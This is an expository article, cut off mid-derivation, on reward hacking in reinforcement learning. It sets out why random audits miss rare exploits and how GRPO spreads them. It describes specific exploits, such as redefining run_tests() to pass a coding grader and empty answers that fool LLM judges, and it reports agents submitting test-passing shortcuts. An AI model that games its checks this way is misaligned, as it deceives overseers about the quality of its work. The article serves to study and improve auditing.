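# Exploration budgets and checking budgets in reinforcement learning: why audits miss rare reward exploits

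## Two budgets in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and updating the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it to models that have already learned to predict text, often for work that a program can score, such as mathematics and code. A training run has an exploration budget and a much smaller checking budget. The exploration budget is the number of attempts the model produces, which reaches about a hundred thousand even in a small academic experiment. The checking budget is the number of those attempts that are reliably judged, either by a person or by a test that takes too many resources to run on every attempt. When the training score disagrees with this judgment, as it sometimes does, training still favors the attempts with high scores.

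### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, such as a written answer to a question. For an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, the rollout also includes every command and result along the way.

A step begins when the training software draws a few tasks and samples several rollouts from the policy for each. An automatic test that takes little compute, the *weak check*, then gives every rollout a score, the *reward*. The check may run a few unit tests (short programs that compare the output of some code with the expected output), match a final answer against a stored solution, or apply a reward model, which is a second network that predicts how people would rate the response. Finally, an optimiser changes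 the policy's parameters slightly to make high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward rollouts less so. The next step samples from the changed policy. The developers never show the policy a model solution, so their aims affect this process only through the score.

### An exploit in a coding task

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment with a deliberate flaw in its weak check. The policy is Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and the tasks come from LeetCode, a collection of programming problems. One task asks for the median of two sorted lists, and the prompt adds that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". That function contains the real tests, but the grader executes the response's code before calling it. If the response defines its own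 run_tests(), that definition replaces the original, and the grader calls it instead.

A response could therefore return zero for every pair of lists, define a `run_tests()` that does nothing, and collect full reward. Wong and colleagues list subtler versions: a test function that checks only the examples printed in the problem, one whose expected values match the response's own wrong answers, and one that prints results without comparing them with anything. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, write the reward for the same loophole as a formula:

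r = 0.5 · 1[the code compiles] + 3 · 1[it passes the real tests *or* its own `run_tests()`]

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The flaw is the word "or".

An *exploit* is a way to pass the weak check while failing the *strong check*, a more reliable test of a single rollout that takes more resources to run. In the LeetCode environment, the strong check is the real test suite, run where the response cannot replace it. In other environments, it may be a human review or a comparison with a trusted reference solution. Applying the strong check to a rollout is called an *audit*.

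This definition depends on the outcome, not on what the code appears to attempt. Wong and colleagues count a response as reward hacking only if it passes its own tests and fails the real ones. A response that replaces the test function but fails even its own version is an unsuccessful attempt and earns only the half point for compiling. If a response replaces the test function and also solves the problem, it is correct by the real tests, even though it contains code that would let a wrong answer pass.

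Even a strong check can miss errors. If the real suite had no test with one of the two lists empty, a program that crashes on an empty list would pass the audit as well. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats its strong check as reliable, and warns that one with blind spots would push the policy toward them.

Four symbols describe how much of a run the auditors examine:

- *N* is the exploration budget, the number of rollouts the policy produces in training. Wong and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 16 problems at every step and trained for 400 steps, which makes *N* = 102,400.
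- *m* is the checking budget, the number of rollouts that receive a strong check. For a sense of scale, *X-Coder* (2026), a study of models for competitive programming, includes a manual inspection of 700 rollouts, though these came from an evaluation of the finished model and not from its training.
- *f* = *m*/*N* is the audited fraction. With 700 audits in a run of 102,400 rollouts, *f* would be just under 0.7 per cent, or about one rollout in 146.
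- *p* is the exploit rate, the share of rollouts that use a given exploit at a given moment of training. It moves during the run, because every update changes the policy.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is the policy's use of exploits. The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compared two reward functions, a true one that expresses what the designers want and a proxy that stands in for it. Write J_true(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true function, and J_proxy(π) for the same quantity under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

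J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Their example is a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1, but the value to the owner falls from 2 to 1.

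Skalse and colleagues also proved that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one ranks them all as equal. Almost any weak check is therefore hackable. However, a pair counts as hackable if the two functions rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never move from the better policy to the worse.

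Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the definition to training on automatic checks. If the weak check never rejects a correct response, the share of rollouts that pass is *g* + *p*, where *g* is the share of correct responses and *p* is here the share of exploits of any kind. Reward hacking occurs when *g* + *p* rises while *g* falls. If correct responses fell from 30 to 20 per cent of rollouts and exploits rose from 0 to 40 per cent, the pass rate would double from 30 to 60 per cent, which would look like steady progress on a chart of reward. Training maximises the sum, and the objective does not depend on how the sum is split between *g* and *p*.

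Collecting more weak verdicts therefore does not help. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, responses and weak verdicts has the same statistical distribution whether or not some of the passing responses are wrong. Their proof assumes that the weak check is the only source of knowledge about correctness. An audit adds another source, such as a programmer who opens a response and finds an empty test function.

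### Groups and advantages

Many of the experiments on this subject use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) credits to Shao and colleagues in 2024. A score of 3.5 may be routine on an easy problem and exceptional on a hard one, so it needs to be compared with a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, the critic, to predict that baseline. GRPO omits the critic. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, it samples a group of responses to the same question and calculates the baseline from their scores. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

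The *advantage* of a response is the distance of its reward above or below the group's average:

A_i = r_i − r̄

where r_i is the reward of response *i* and r̄ is the mean of the group. Many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the numbers but keeps their signs. Ignoring some refinements that limit the size of each change, the update to the parameters is the sum of A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x) over the responses. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes response y_i to prompt x more likely. The advantage determines whether the update goes along that direction or against it, and how far.

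For example, a group of four responses to the median problem might contain one that solves it, one that uses the exploit, and two honest failures. The LeetCode rewards are 3.5 for code that compiles and passes and 0.5 for code that compiles and fails.

| Response | Weak check | Strong check | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if an audit resets the exploit's reward to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
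| Correct solution | pass | pass | 3.5 | +1.5 | +2.25 |
| Wrong solution with an empty `run_tests()` | pass | fail | 3.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 |
| Wrong solution | fail | fail | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Another wrong solution | fail | fail | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

The mean reward is 2.0, so the correct solution and the exploit each have an advantage of +1.5. (Dividing by the standard deviation, about 1.73, turns the four advantages into plus or minus 0.87.) The exploit therefore gets half of the group's upward push. If an auditor catches the exploit and the training software gives it the reward of an ordinary failure, the mean drops to 1.25, the exploit's advantage turns negative, and the correct solution's advantage rises.

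On a problem too hard for the policy, three responses may fail while the fourth uses the exploit. By the same arithmetic, the exploit then has an advantage of +2.25 and is the only response that the update makes more likely. If all four responses use the exploit, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group makes the exploit neither more nor less likely.

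### Why auditors cannot check everything

Using the strong check as the reward would require running it on every rollout. Li and colleagues write that a stronger check usually exists but takes too many resources to run that often. They acknowledge that this does not hold for their own experiments, including one set in the LeetCode environment, where the real tests take few resources to run. The scarcity in such experiments is artificial, because researchers run the strong check on every rollout to measure the exploit rate but pass only a limited number of the verdicts to the training process.

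Checking repairs to real software takes machine time, but the human work is the greater burden. SWE-bench, a benchmark of such repairs, runs only the test files that a project's developers changed when they fixed the same fault, and accepts a repair that passes them. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also ran the projects' other test files on repairs by three tools, and on average 7.8 per cent of the accepted repairs failed. That stronger check needed only more computing. To find repairs that pass every existing test but are still wrong, someone has to compare them with the developers' own fix, and Wang and colleagues describe doing this by hand as labour-intensive, error-prone and impossible to scale.

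Human attention is even scarcer when the rollout comes from an agent. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, describes tools for reading the transcripts of long evaluations, which can fill hundreds of pages. One run it examined, in which an agent tried to produce a machine-learning paper, generated about 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The main agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and that work accounted for 89 per cent of the tokens. A reviewer of such a run must connect events far apart in the record and often needs expert knowledge to judge them. Pilditch and colleagues note that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts. An evaluation team may have only a few runs to read, but training on tasks of the same kind would multiply the transcripts by the number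 of rollouts.

The usual response is to read only a sample of transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset and suggests picking some for closer review, including successful runs that finished in suspiciously few steps. Automated monitors, usually other language models, can read far more than people can, but they also make errors.

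### The claim about the two budgets

An exploit can occur in training but be too rare to appear in the small sample of rollouts that auditors check. The weak check used in training still rewards it, and later updates make it more common. More training compute produces more rollouts but not more audits, so the gap between the two widens unless developers audit a large enough share of rollouts to keep exploits detectable.

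These two sentences contain three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. The claim about search is that the policy's rollouts include exploits that the audits miss. Suppose an exploit occurs at a constant rate of one in ten thousand rollouts. A run of 102,400 rollouts would contain about ten instances, while 700 randomly chosen audits would contain 0.07 on average. The claim is weaker if the exploit is common from the start or if auditors can tell where to look.

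The gap grows with compute when the extra compute goes into more attempts and the number of reviewers stays the same. A developer could instead spend some of the money on audits, or use the compute for a larger model or longer rollouts. Longer rollouts would leave *N* unchanged but make each audit slower.

The remaining claim, that some ratio of audits to rollouts keeps exploits detectable, is the least obvious. The chance that a random sample contains an exploit depends almost entirely on the number of audits and the exploit rate, so 700 audits are about as informative in a run of a hundred thousand rollouts as in a run of ten million. Run size matters because a larger *N* lets training reward exploits with a smaller *p*.

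## How the ratio of audits to rollouts decides what is seen

The simplest way to calculate how often audits miss a rewarded exploit is to assume that each rollout uses the exploit independently with the same probability *p*, that auditors pick rollouts at random, and that they recognise every exploit they read. The formulas and worked cases below are original calculations from these assumptions, except where a source is named.

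### One formula with two budgets

A single rollout avoids the exploit with probability 1 − *p*, so all *N* rollouts avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^N. The run therefore contains the exploit at least once with probability

P(run) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The same reasoning applies to the *m* rollouts that auditors read:

P(audits) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^N is very close to e^(−Np). The product *Np* is the average number of exploits in the run, and *mp* is the average number among the audited rollouts.

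Suppose a training run has ten million rollouts, auditors read 1,000 of them chosen at random, and one rollout in a million contains an exploit. Training then rewards ten exploits on average, and the chance that it rewards at least one is 99.995 per cent. The audited sample contains 0.001 exploits on average, so the chance that auditors read one is about 0.1 per cent.

| Exploit rate *p* | Average number in 10 million rollouts | Chance that the run contains one | Chance that 1,000 audits include one |
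|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | practically 100% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | practically 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | practically 100% | over 99.99% |

The last column repeats the one before it, shifted down four rows, because each row differs from the next by a factor of ten and the run has 10,000 times as many rollouts as audits.

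Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same gap between testing a model and releasing it. Developers test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while a released model answers billions a day. A behaviour that never occurs in testing can therefore appear in use, even if the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Their formula gives each query *i* its own probability p_i of producing the behaviour, and the chance that at least one of *n* queries does so is

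1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

In a training run, the exploit rate differs between tasks and changes with every update. If the probability of the exploit is small in each rollout, the chance that the run contains it is close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of those probabilities. This chance depends only on S, which is the expected number of rollouts that contain the exploit.

Rates as low as those in the middle of the table occur in practice. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers to supply the reward. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, 19 of the model's 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200, belonged to one of 14 known families of such answers. One training run without deliberately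 added exploits produced 76,800 rollouts, five of which belonged to one of these families. Auditors reading 700 of those rollouts at random would have had a less than 5 per cent chance of seeing any of the five. None of the families took hold in that run, so an exploit that occurs a few times does not always spread.

### Rates that fall between the budgets

Some exploit rates are high enough that the run almost surely contains the exploit and low enough that the audits almost surely do not. If "almost surely" means a probability of 95 per cent, the run contains the exploit when *Np* is at least 3.0, because e^(−3.0) is about 0.05. The audits contain no example when *mp* is at most 0.051, because e^(−0.051) is about 0.95. Both conditions hold for

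3.0/N ≤ p ≤ 0.051/m

With ten million rollouts and 1,000 audits, this range runs from about one in 3.3 million to about one in 19,500. Its upper end is 171 times its lower end. In general, the width of the range in powers of ten is

log₁₀(N/m) − 1.77

which is 2.23 in this case. A stricter or looser meaning of "almost surely" changes the 1.77 but not the first term. Above the range lies an uncertain region, from about one in 19,500 to one in 333, where 1,000 audits may or may not include the exploit.

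If a developer runs ten times as many rollouts but the same number of audits, the lower end of the range falls by a factor of ten and the upper end stays where it is. If the developer also runs ten times as many audits, both ends fall by a factor of ten, so the range covers rarer exploits but is just as wide in powers of ten. For the run of 102,400 rollouts and the 700 audits described earlier, *N*/*m* is only 146, and the range is narrow, from about one in 34,000 to one in 13,600. The range disappears when there are fewer than about 58 rollouts per audit.

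The formula gives the width of the range, not the number of exploits in it. Many real exploits are far more common. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 384 rewarded rollouts from a public training set of software repairs and found nine wrong repairs, a rate of 2.3 per cent. At that rate, about 130 random audits would be enough to include at least one wrong repair. However, the rate covers every kind of wrong repair, and any single exploit may be much rarer.

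### The rule of three

When auditors find nothing, the exploit may still be present. To see how common it could be, one can solve for the rate at which *m* audits would miss it only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05

m · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/m

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small. After *m* audits that find no exploit, the exploit rate is therefore below about 3/*m* with 95 per cent confidence, or 4.6/*m* with 99 per cent confidence. Statisticians call the 95 per cent bound the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and restrict it to samples larger than 30.

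If 1,000 audits find no exploits, the ceiling on the exploit rate is 0.3 per cent, or 30,000 exploits in a run of ten million rollouts. The true number may well be zero, because 3/*m* is the highest plausible rate, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such ceilings compounds this pessimism. For example, if 100 audits in each of ten equally large sets of tasks find nothing, the ceiling for each set is 3 per cent, but the overall ceiling is only 0.3 per cent because all 1,000 audits count towards it.

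Researchers who evaluate language models already report an upper bound when they find no exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures exploits by models that use software tools, gives an upper bound of 1.3 per cent for the models with rates near zero. In 1,300 rollouts of *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, agents submitted 132 solutions that clearly bypassed the automatic check, but none earned any reward. By the rule of three, up to 0.23 per cent of rollouts could contain a successful bypass, and up to 2.3 per cent of submitted bypasses could succeed. The second figure is more useful to a developer who plans to train on such tasks. If training produced 10,000 similar attempts, as many as 230 could earn reward.

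The second ceiling is calculated as if the 132 attempts were independent draws, but they clustered in tasks that ask an agent to reconstruct a reference program. Rates also differed between models, with two submitting bypasses in more than a fifth of their rollouts and another in 0.5 per cent. The reliability of a zero count also depends on how thorough the search was. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long.

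### The lag before the first catch

Suppose that auditors work during training and read each rollout with probability *f*. Number the rewarded exploits in the order in which they occur. The first one that auditors read is number *k* if they skip the *k* − 1 before it and read that one, which has probability

(1 − f)^(k − 1) · f

On average, auditors first catch an exploit at exploit number 1/*f*. The chance that they skip all of the first *k* exploits is (1 − *f*)^*k*, which falls to 5 per cent when *k* is about 3/*f*, so they have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the first 3/*f* exploits.

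With 1,000 audits for ten million rollouts, the audited fraction *f* is one in 10,000. On average, the first exploit caught is the 10,000th to occur. Half the time, the first catch comes by about the 6,900th exploit, and in 5 per cent of cases it comes after the 30,000th.

This result does not depend on the exploit rate. At a constant rate of one in a million, 10,000 exploits would take ten billion rollouts, so the example run would probably end before an audit caught one. If training raised the rate to one in ten, the next 10,000 exploits would take only 100,000 rollouts. Audits catch a fast-spreading exploit after fewer rollouts, but training has rewarded it just as many times by then. Random audits at this ratio will usually find only exploits that have already spread.

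The calculation assumes that auditors sample steadily and return their verdicts at once. If a run produces 100,000 rollouts a day and a tenth of them use the exploit, each day of review delay allows another 10,000 exploits. The calculation also includes only the exploits up to the first catch. Whether more follow depends on whether developers repair the weak check or only penalise the rollout they caught.

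### Three standards of detectability

Developers could mean at least three things by keeping exploits detectable, and the number of audits they need depends on which one they choose.

The simplest aim is to keep the exploit rate below some value ε. By the rule of three, checking this with 95% confidence takes *m* = 3/ε audits that find no exploit, however many rollouts the run contains.

A developer may instead want to show that the total number of exploits in the run is below *T*. If the run contains *T* exploits, the audits miss all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^T, or about e^(−fT). This is 5 per cent when *f* = 3/*T*. The developer then needs *m* = 3*N*/*T* audits, a number that grows in proportion to the size of the run.

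The third aim is to catch the exploit early, before training has rewarded it *R* times. Given the lag, this requires *f* = 3/*R*, or *m* = 3*N*/*R* audits over the whole run. The formula is the same as for the total, but developers can check a total after training, from stored rollouts, whereas catching the exploit early requires auditors to keep pace with the run.

| Rollouts in the run | Audits to show a rate below 0.1% | Audits to show fewer than 1,000 exploits in total | Audits to catch one of the first 500 exploits |
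|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 10 million | 3,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 billion | 3,000 | 3 million | 6 million |

The absolute number of audits matters for estimating what share of rollouts contain exploits, but if the damage depends on how many exploits are rewarded during training, the ratio of audits to rollouts matters.

Even when auditors only want to estimate the share of rollouts that contain an exploit, they have to account for the policy changing during training. A thousand audits spread evenly over 400 steps include only 100 from the last 40. If auditors find no exploits in the 1,000, the ceiling on the average rate for the run is 0.3 per cent, but the ceiling for the last 40 steps is 3 per cent. A developer who wants a ceiling of ε for every stretch of 40 steps needs 3/ε audits in each stretch, so the total number of audits grows with the number of steps.

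The experiments by Lyu and colleagues give a rough idea of *R*. To make exploits common enough to study, they fine-tuned the starting model on data with a planned share of worthless answers. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps of 256 rollouts each and tested it every ten steps. They counted an exploit as having taken hold when its share of test answers was at least five percentage points above the starting level in two tests in a row. By then, training had rewarded the exploit between 234 and 804 times.

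Auditors would have to read 1.3 per cent of rollouts to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the exploit before the 234th reward, or 0.37 per cent to have the same chance before the 804th. That is about 985 or 287 audits in a run of 76,800 rollouts, and about 128,000 or 37,000 in a run of ten million. With a fixed budget of 700 audits, they would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one of the first 234 exploits in the smaller run and a 1.6 per cent chance in the larger.

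We can also express the lag in training steps. Lyu and colleagues define the *exposure* of an exploit as the expected number of times it is rewarded per step at the start of training. This equals the number of rollouts per step, multiplied by the share that use the exploit and by the rate at which the judge accepts it. The average lag in steps is then 1/(*f* × exposure), as long as the exploit has not begun to spread. In their main runs, the lowest exposure at which an exploit took hold was 1.92. With 700 audits for 76,800 rollouts, audits would first catch such an exploit after about 57 steps and 110 rewards.

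These values of *R* come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and from exploits the researchers had added. They may also depend on the batch size, which was the same in every run. An update averages over the rollouts in a step, so with ten times as many rollouts per step, each exploit might move the policy only a tenth as far. *N* and *R* would then both be ten times as large, and 3*N*/*R* would not change. If so, a developer could enlarge the batches without adding audits, but would need more audits to train for more steps. Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

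### Auditors who miss exploits

Veterinary authorities face a similar problem when they test a sample of animals to show that a region is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* lists three assumptions behind the simple calculations: that the test separates infected from healthy animals perfectly, that every animal is equally likely to be infected, and that every animal is equally likely to be tested. All three usually fail, both in animal testing and in audits of rollouts.

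Let *s* be the *sensitivity* of the auditors, the probability that they recognise an exploit when they read one. An exploit now leads to a catch only if auditors both select it and recognise it, so *fs* replaces *f* and *ms* replaces *m*:

- The chance of a catch among *m* random audits is 1 − (1 − sp)^m.
- The ceiling after *m* audits without a find is 3/(sm).
- The average lag is 1/(fs) exploits.
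- An early catch requires f = 3/(sR).

If auditors recognise half of the exploits they read, 1,000 audits catch as many exploits, on average, as 500 audits that miss none. In the example run, auditors would first catch an exploit at the 20,000th on average instead of the 10,000th, and the ceiling would rise from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent.

Measuring *s* is difficult because it requires knowing about the exploits that auditors missed. Rajan ran 873 accepted repairs from a coding agent's training data alongside the correct repairs, and 169 gave a different answer from the correct repair in a situation that the task described. One language model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong and most of the rest to be harmless. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong. If all 92 repairs that either model marked were wrong, the first model had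 a sensitivity of 65 per cent and the second 96 per cent. No person labelled these cases, so some of the additional 32 may have been harmless.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems with editable test files and held back some tests as a stronger check. In three cases, Claude Code submitted a shortcut that passed both the visible and the held-back tests but did not solve the problem in general. Language-model judges were better at recognising clear reward hacking, but there were only 12 confirmed examples. Even a judge that recognised all 12 could miss up to 22 per cent of exploits, by the exact form of the rule of three. Gabor and colleagues also reviewed only a few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so the 12 may leave out exploits that every method missed.

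If auditors always recognise one exploit and never recognise another, their average sensitivity *s* is 50 per cent, but the lag for the second exploit is infinite. The lag was also infinite for the three shortcuts under the held-back tests, which would accept them however often anyone ran the tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models on 517 coding transcripts, 268 of which contained a reward hack, and found that detection varied widely between kinds of exploit. The models were fairly good at identifying changes to test files, which are visible in the code, but scored much lower on exploits that depend on the purpose of the task, such as the use of leaked information.

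The best model in that experiment had a "detection rate" of 45 per cent when it read transcripts one at a time, and 63 per cent when it could compare several. These figures are F1 scores, which fall when a model raises false alarms as well as when it misses hacks, so they are not values of *s*. Another model raised no false alarms but missed many of the hacks.

A second auditor helps less if it misses the same exploits as the first. Two auditors who each recognise 50 per cent of exploits would together recognise 75 per cent if they were independent. However, the three best models that Deshpande and colleagues tested agreed with one another on 90.9 per cent of transcripts, so they probably missed many of the same exploits.

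False alarms also use up the checking budget, because someone has to sort through them. In the same experiment, all the models flagged 3.5 per cent of the harmless transcripts. At that rate, 1,000 audits would produce about 35 false alarms. If one rollout in a million contained an exploit, there would be about 35,000 false alarms for every real exploit.

### Exploits confined to a few environments

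A loophole often works in only one *environment*, meaning one task together with its tests and tools. Rajan found one incorrect repair that skipped the correction only when particular test functions called it, and another that worked only for the file names in the test. Neither would earn reward on a different task.

Suppose the ten million rollouts come from 10,000 environments, with 1,000 rollouts in each, and only one environment has a loophole. If 1 per cent of the rollouts in that environment exploit it, the run contains ten exploits, and the overall rate is again one in a million. Training may then raise the rate in that environment to 100 per cent, but the overall rate cannot exceed one in 10,000 unless the behaviour carries over to other tasks.

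| Share of the environment's rollouts that use the exploit | Exploits in the run, at this share throughout | Chance of a catch with 1,000 random audits | With 10,000 random audits | With one random audit in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |

Even if the exploit takes over its environment completely, 1,000 random audits have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. On average, 10,000 exploits occur before an audit finds one, and the environment can produce only a tenth of that number. These exploits are a small share of the run, so a developer who only wants to limit the overall exploit rate may not care about them. They matter more if the task is important in itself or if the policy learns a habit that it applies elsewhere.

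Auditing one rollout in each environment uses the same budget as 10,000 random audits, but it covers every environment. It is therefore certain to reveal an exploit used in every rollout of an environment. It is little better than random sampling while the exploit is rare within its environment. Auditors would need about 300 audits per environment, or three million in all, for a 95 per cent chance of catching an exploit used in 1 per cent of an environment's rollouts.

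Auditing only the rollouts that pass the weak check can reduce that number, because an exploit by definition passes it. If the task is so hard that no honest attempt passes, the ten rewarded rollouts in the environment are all exploits, and auditing any one of them reveals the loophole. If half of the honest attempts pass, only about 2 per cent of the rewarded rollouts are exploits, and the advantage is small. Exploits may also be most likely to spread on hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues trained on separate sets of hard and easy problems, and exploits took hold in 12 of 21 runs on the hard set and none on the easy set.

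Auditors who have taken the time to understand one task may prefer to read several of its rollouts before moving on. Grouping audits in this way reduces their value. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction for animals that live in herds, and therefore tend to resemble one another. The *design effect* is

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where *b* is the number of animals sampled per herd and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 for no more than average to 1 for identical. A sample of *m* animals is worth about *m*/D independent ones.

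In the example, ρ is roughly the share of the environment's rollouts that use the exploit. If auditors read ten rollouts in each of 100 environments and the share is 1 per cent, D is 1.09 and grouping does almost no harm. Once every rollout in that environment uses the exploit, D is 10, and the 1,000 audits provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. The auditors then have a 1 per cent chance of including the exploitable environment, compared with 10 per cent if they read one rollout in each of 1,000 environments.

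Developers can also audit the environment by trying to exploit it. The chance of finding the loophole then depends on the attacker's skill, not on how often the policy uses it. Rajan asked language models to write repairs that would pass a task's tests without fixing the fault, ran these repairs, and compared their behaviour with that of the developers' own solution. For the first attacker, the model calls for 50 tasks cost $1.43, so attacking 10,000 environments would cost about $290, plus the computing to run the repairs and check the results. The comparison needs a correct solution for every task, which some training sets don't provide.

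Such attacks show that one exploitable environment in 10,000 is an extreme case. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes attacks by three leading models on 1,860 command-line agent tasks. Instructed to look for exploits, the models succeeded in 409 of the environments, or 22 per cent. At that rate, a developer who attacked 13 environments at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that was exploitable, but would learn little about the particular loopholes in the others. The paper also reports different exploits within one task, so blocking one could leave others open.

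The rule of three also applies when an attack finds no exploits. Rajan reports that an attacking agent exploited none of 61 science tasks. If those tasks were a random sample from a larger set, the same agent could still exploit up to 4.9 per cent of the set, or 490 environments in 10,000.

The work of attacking every environment grows with the number of environments, not the number of rollouts, so a developer can train longer on the same tasks without repeating it. However, the result depends on the attacker. In Rajan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 exploited 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited an average of 57.8 per cent over three attempts. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28 or 29 tasks in each attempt but 35 across all three, so each attempt missed at least six. If the policy becomes more capable than the model that attacked its environments, it may find loopholes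 that the audit missed.

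## How a rewarded exploit spreads while the score rises

An exploit that audits miss does little harm if it stays rare. Whether it spreads depends on how much each reward shifts the policy towards it and how quickly correct answers become more common at the same time.

### The push from a single reward

GRPO compares a response only with the others in its group, so an exploit gets the strongest push when almost everything around it fails. Suppose that *k* of the *K* responses in a group pass the weak check, and that every pass earns one reward and every failure a lower one. After division by the group's standard deviation, each passing response has the advantage

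A = √( (K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k) )

Li and colleagues use this formula for an exploit that no auditor catches. The size of the reward does not appear in it. A passing response lies (K − k)/K of the gap between the two rewards above the group's mean, and the standard deviation is proportional to the same gap, so the gap cancels out. For groups of 16, the size used in the LeetCode environment, the values are:

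| Passing responses in the group (*k*) | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 |

An exploit that is the only pass in its group gets nearly four times the advantage of one that shares the group with seven other passes. This helps explain why exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiments spread only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones. On easy problems, even exploits that began with an exposure of 9.4 expected rewards per step did not become more frequent.

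Each reward makes the exploit slightly more likely to recur, which brings more rewards. The effect is modest at first. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the first exploits to take hold had been rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate up to that point. A single reward therefore seldom determines whether an exploit takes hold, but a few hundred rewards can.

### Exploits against correct answers

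Correct answers earn the same reward as exploits and compete with them. Moya and colleagues work out which of the two gains. As before, let *g* be the share of responses that are correct and *p* the share that are exploits of any kind. The pass rate is then a = g + p, and exploits make up a share q = p/(g + p) of the passing responses. The log-odds

z = ln(p/g)

are zero when exploits and correct answers are equally common, and they rise when exploits gain on correct answers.

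Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth movement of the parameters in whatever direction raises the pass rate fastest. They also give each kind of response a direction of its own, the one that raises its probability fastest in proportion: s_H for exploits, s_G for correct answers and s_N for rejected answers. (Each is the gradient of the logarithm of that group's probability.) The log-odds rise if the movement of training lies closer to the direction for exploits than to the direction for correct answers:

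dz/dt = (s_H − s_G) · ∇a

The gradient of the pass rate, ∇a, is a mixture of the three directions:

∇a = a(1 − a) [ (1 − q)s_G + q·s_H − s_N ]

Putting this into the previous line and collecting terms gives

dz/dt = a(1 − a) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

Exploits gain on correct answers exactly when the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term in the bracket *hack bias*. It arises because exploits make up a share *q* of the rewarded responses, which moves the update towards them. It is never negative, but close to zero while exploits are rare.

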